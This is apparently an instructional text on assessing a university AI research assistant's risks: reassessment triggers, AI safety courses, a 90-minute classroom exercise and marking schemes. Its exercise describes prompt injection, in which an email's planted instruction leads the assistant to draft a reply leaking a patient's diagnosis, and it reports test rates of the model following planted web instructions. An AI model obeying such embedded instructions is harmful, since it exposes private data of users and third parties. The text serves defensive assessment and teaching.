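| New tool or permission | The access table and every path that could use it | Keep the tool switched off |
| New user group | Misuse paths, the number of tasks and the files people upload | Give the group no accounts |
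| Incident or near miss | The failed step, and any other path that shares it | Withdraw the permission involved |

Under the Code, a developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier justification must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. The same rule would suit the university, which would otherwise tend to turn on useful new tools and put off assessing them. The Code also treats serious incidents and near misses involving similar models as reasons to reassess. If another university's assistant leaks a manuscript through a link in a report, this university should rerun its own link test that week.

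To catch unannounced changes to the model, the university runs the same 50 test tasks every week and compares the results with earlier ones. It reopens the assessment if there is a sudden change in the refusal rate or in the number of planted instructions the model follows, even if the version number is the same.

Some changes are too gradual for any of these checks to catch. Researchers may set more tasks each month, or attackers may slowly take more interest in universities. Developers that follow the Code generally have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and the university adopts the same interval. The committee also meets sooner if the scans find a fifth planted page within any 12 months, even though the assistant has no confidential files to leak.

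## Teaching people to carry out and review an assessment

The university's assessment has to remain usable after the person who wrote it leaves. Someone new will have to rerun the tests, and the committee will have to judge whether the results make sense. Existing courses can teach these people the vocabulary and give them plenty to discuss, but most offer little practice in assessing a specific system.

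### What existing courses practise

Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, devotes a chapter to safety engineering. The author directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. The chapter starts with likelihood and severity, then adds two more factors:

risk = probability × severity × exposure × vulnerability

On a slippery floor, exposure is how many people walk across it, and probability is the chance that each person falls. Severity depends on how hard the floor is, and vulnerability on how easily their bones break. Hendrycks uses the equation to look for remedies and doesn't claim it is mathematically rigorous. The university can do little about its exposure, which is the number of planted pages the assistant opens, but it could make itself less vulnerable by filing patent applications before researchers upload their manuscripts.

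The chapter also explains the *bow tie*, a diagram with an accident in the middle, measures to prevent it on the left and measures to limit the damage on the right. A student could draw one for a leaked manuscript in ten minutes, with the traffic block on the left and the list of co-authors to call on the right.

Hendrycks suggests in the book that a new layer of defence will often remove about 90% of the remaining risk, but this rule of thumb needs care. The university's second filter stopped only 35% of the planted pages that got past the first, because both had the same weakness.

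The Center for AI Safety includes review questions with answers in the online edition, so readers can test their understanding of the terms. The chapter covers STPA only briefly, so readers get less help with carrying out an analysis. The center's *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* ran in 2024, with nine weeks of reading and discussion followed by a four-week personal project. A student could assess a small assistant from start to finish in those four weeks.

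The CSIS guide for beginners explains how to judge a dangerous capability but sets no exercises. It does list six things an evaluation should record, and a teacher can turn these into a worksheet. A completed one for the anonymous volunteer might read:

- **Harm:** a reader of the draft learns who the volunteer is.
- **Actor:** a researcher in another department, who already has the draft.
- **Obstacle the assistant removes:** hours of matching details to public records.
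- **What changes:** he can try all 300 volunteers instead of one.
- **What still stands in his way:** he has to be sent the draft.
- **Use in defence:** the draft's author can run the same search first and remove the details that give people away.

Students who go straight from a capability to a harm will probably miss the last item.

BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, runs a free 30-hour course called *Technical AI Safety*. For each unit, students spend two to three hours reading and writing, then two hours in discussion with about eight others. The course covers evaluations and red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In one unit, students choose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta and spend an hour studying how that company tests for safety. This is good preparation for reading a developer's system card.

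BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* is a 25-hour course in the same format. Its current unit on pathways to harm covers loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse, and BlueDot has added a session on the Hugging Face incident. An earlier version from 2026 allowed 55 minutes for mapping threats and 35 for deciding which mattered most. Students practise arguing about dangers to a whole society rather than tracing a leak through one product. But Landes says in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* that other groups can use the curricula largely without asking permission, so a university could keep the readings and replace one discussion with an exercise on its own assistant.

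Some university courses give more practice in reviewing. One AI safety course at Stanford University bases 10% of the grade on the quality of two peer reviews. In Princeton University's *COS 598A*, an advanced seminar, debates about papers count for 35% of the grade. Students who have had to argue against a paper in public should be better at finding weak claims in a safety case. By contrast, MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a student reading group, covers threat models but assigns no work outside its weekly meetings.

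Life sciences courses on *dual-use* research cover work that could do harm as well as good. UCR Extension, part of the University of California, Riverside, teaches professionals to identify and assess biological threats in a six-week course. Windpress' *Advances in Global Pandemic Preparedness* describes a week-long course, organised under the Biological Weapons Convention, that combined lectures on subjects such as risk assessment with laboratory training and simulation exercises. The university running the assistant could hold a similar simulation by telling the staff on duty at four o'clock on a Friday that a manuscript has leaked, then timing how long they take to switch off the assistant.

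### Whether training or tools help

There is little evidence that any of this training makes people better at foreseeing harm. BlueDot Impact reports that it has trained more than 10,000 people and lists the organisations where they work. This may show that its courses help people find jobs, but not that participants find more paths to harm than they would have without the training.

In 2024, Zijie Wang and colleagues tested Farsight, a tool that helps people identify potential harms from an application they are building on a language model. It shows them news reports about AI incidents related to the instructions they have written for the model. It also suggests possible uses of the application, the people each use might affect and the harms that might follow, all of which the user can edit. They designed it with ten people who build AI prototypes, then ran a user study with 42 participants,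 who were better at identifying harms on their own after using it.

This is encouraging, but naming harms is only the first part of an assessment. The result does not show whether participants could trace a complete path or estimate how likely it was. The suggestions also came from a 2024 language model, and a tool built on a current model could do better or worse.

A university can test its training cheaply by taking two old assessments and planting five errors in each, such as a missing step or a figure with no source. Murray and colleagues did something similar with their single expert reviewer. Half the trainees would review the first assessment before the training and the second after it. The other half would review them in the opposite order, in case one assessment is easier. The marker should count false alarms as well as errors found, because a trainee could find all five errors by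 objecting to every line.

### Filling in METR's template

Students can practise on METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary developer, based it mainly on the EU Code and put it in the public domain. It contains finished wording, blanks and notes in brackets. For example, the developer has to fill in the probability that its models will pass their highest risk tier within a certain number of months, then give its reasons, assumptions and main uncertainties.

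The university can keep the order of the headings and replace the catastrophic harms with harms relevant to its own work, such as a leaked manuscript. It can drop the duties only a developer can carry out, such as protecting a trained model from theft. The rules about timing need little change because METR's imaginary developer runs a light evaluation before it gives a model new tools or lets new teams use it, much as the university already plans to do.

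The finished wording is riskier than the blanks because people can leave it unchanged. METR warns in its notes that the example safeguards may not be sufficient for the risks they accompany, and that benchmark scores do not map clearly onto real-world harm. A hurried user could delete the notes and keep everything else, and so make promises that nobody has checked. For example, one safeguard is to verify that thousands of hours of attacks produce no method that gets past all the model's defences, and a university that left this in would be claiming to have done work it could never afford.

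The examples also go out of date. METR last updated the draft in August 2025, and its example cyber tier begins when a model succeeds half the time on problems that take a typical expert eight hours. The leading developers' models have probably passed that tier, so it could no longer serve as the unreached tier that the EU Code requires.

A teacher can check for thoughtless answers by replacing the assistant's name with the name of something else and seeing whether the answer still holds. "Staff will monitor the system for unusual activity" would be just as true of a car park, while "The duty officer gets an alert if the assistant opens more than 50 files in one task" could only be about a system like this one. The teacher can also leave in a heading that does not apply, such as laboratory equipment, and see who writes about it anyway.

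### An exercise for 90 minutes

The students receive this description:

> A hospital library gives 300 doctors an assistant that searches the web and a database of published papers. The assistant opens pages from the search results and writes a two-page summary with references. It cannot open hospital files, log in to anything or keep notes after a task ends. In tests, 8 of 200 references did not support the claims they were cited for, and the assistant followed 3 of 20 instructions planted in web pages.

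1. **Ten minutes.** Each student reads the description alone.
2. **Fifteen minutes.** In pairs, they list what the assistant can read, write and send.
3. **Twenty minutes.** Each pair writes two paths to harm and gives a range for any step that the tests cover. A pair that gets stuck can work backwards from the harm with an attack tree.
4. **Five minutes.** The teacher announces that the assistant has gained email and memory. It can read a doctor's whole mailbox and send messages that the doctor approves. It also keeps notes from one task to the next.
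5. **Twenty minutes.** The pairs mark each entry as new, changed or unchanged, with a reason, and rewrite their paths where necessary.
6. **Twenty minutes.** The pairs swap papers and mark them.

A good answer would look like this:

| Entry | Before | With email and memory | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | No access | Reads letters about patients; sends approved messages | New |
| Memory | Keeps nothing | Reads and writes notes that outlast the task | New |
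| Web search | Sends terms based on the doctor's question | May also send words from emails or old notes | Changed |
| Path: a doctor relies on a summary that misstates a paper | The mistake affects one summary | The mistake may stay in memory and reappear in later summaries | Changed |
| Path: a planted instruction distorts a summary | The doctor reads something false | The instruction may also expose a patient's details, or stay in memory until a later task | Changed |
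| Test: 8 of 200 references fail | 4%, with a 95% range of about 2% to 8% | Still applies to tasks that use neither new tool | Unchanged for those tasks |

Many students will probably miss the change to the web search row, because the search tool itself is the same. The row changes because the assistant now has private text that it could put into a search.

The answer should also include at least one new path in full. For example, a stranger sends a doctor an email containing an instruction to AI systems. The doctor later asks the assistant to find a paper that a colleague recommended by email. While looking for it, the assistant reads the stranger's email, follows the instruction and drafts a reply that contains a patient's diagnosis. The doctor approves the reply without reading it to the end, and the stranger threatens to tell the patient's employer.

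In the tests, the assistant followed the hidden instruction 15% of the time, with a 95% range of about 3% to 38%. Those tests used web pages, so a careful student will say that the rate for email could fall outside that range. Nobody knows how many emails with hidden instructions arrive, so the best answer for the yearly rate is "unknown", with a suggestion for finding out, such as scanning a month of incoming mail for them.

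### Marking the answers

| What earns marks | Marks |
|---|---|
| Two complete paths, at four marks each | 8 |
| Entries correctly marked as new, changed or unchanged, with reasons | 4 |
| A source for every figure, or a note that it is a guess | 4 |
| Ranges that fit the evidence, and "unknown" where there is none | 4 |

The marker gives a path one mark if it starts with the hazard, two if it has every step in order, and one if it includes who gets hurt and how. The marker reads only the two paths the pair has chosen.

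Suppose one pair lists 15 risks, such as "privacy: high" and "hacking: medium". It might get two marks out of 20, for noticing that email and memory are new. Another pair writes only two paths, but both are complete, every figure has a source, and it labels every entry correctly. It loses all four marks for ranges because it wrote "15%" without giving a range, so it gets 16.

Students who train for this marking scheme may stop looking after two paths, but a real assessment also has to be broad. The teacher can correct for this at the end by listing all the different paths on the board and asking the class what is still missing. A fluent but impossible story may also look complete, so the marker should give no marks for a path that depends on something the description rules out, such as the assistant opening the hospital's files.

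Students need separate practice in giving ranges that match their uncertainty. The teacher can ask ten factual questions with known answers and have each student give a range for each that they are 90% sure contains the true answer. About nine of the ten ranges should be right. If six or fewer are, the student is almost certainly overconfident, since someone whose ranges were right 90% of the time would score that low only about once in 80 attempts. A student can get all ten right and learn nothing by giving very wide ranges, so the class should compare widths too.

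### Measuring agreement between assessors

If two groups assess the same assistant and reach different conclusions, at least one has made a mistake or they read the description differently. Suppose each group reviews the same 20 possible risks and marks ten as relevant.

| | Group B: relevant | Group B: not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A: relevant** | 7 | 3 |
| **Group A: not relevant** | 3 | 7 |

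They agree on 14 of the 20, or 70%. That sounds respectable, but two groups that tossed a coin for each risk would agree on about ten. *Cohen's kappa* is a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

(0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The two groups are therefore 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. With only 20 risks, this figure is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about 0 to 0.8. A teacher who wants to compare two ways of training assessors will need a much longer list or many more groups.

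The chance correction matters most when nearly everything gets the same answer. Suppose each group had marked 17 of the 20 risks as relevant, and they had again agreed on 14. They would have agreed on about 15 by chance, so kappa would be about −0.18, even though the raw agreement would still be 70%. Kappa also gives every disagreement the same weight, whether it concerns a dangerous drug dose or a footnote, so the groups should read the list of disagreements as well as the score.

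High agreement doesn't show that the groups are right. Suppose the teacher's answer key shows that both groups were right on 11 of the 14 risks they agreed about and wrong on the other three. Each group was also right on three of the six risks they disagreed about, so each has 14 correct answers out of 20.

The groups then discuss their six disagreements, and Group B, which has the quieter members, gives way on all of them. Kappa rises from 0.4 to 1, but both groups still have 14 correct answers. They have also lost the disagreements, which had shown them where to look for more evidence.

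Discussion can improve accuracy when it reveals a fact or a misunderstanding, as it did for the staff who estimated the number of planted pages. The groups should still write down their answers before they talk, and calculate kappa from those initial answers. Afterwards, they can change an answer only if they record a reason other than how sure the others seemed.

To find out whether discussion made the groups more accurate, the teacher needs risks with checkable answers. Khoo and colleagues' example, with its two lists that do not match, provides some. Researcher cannot operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, so a group that marks that risk as relevant is wrong even if every other group agrees.
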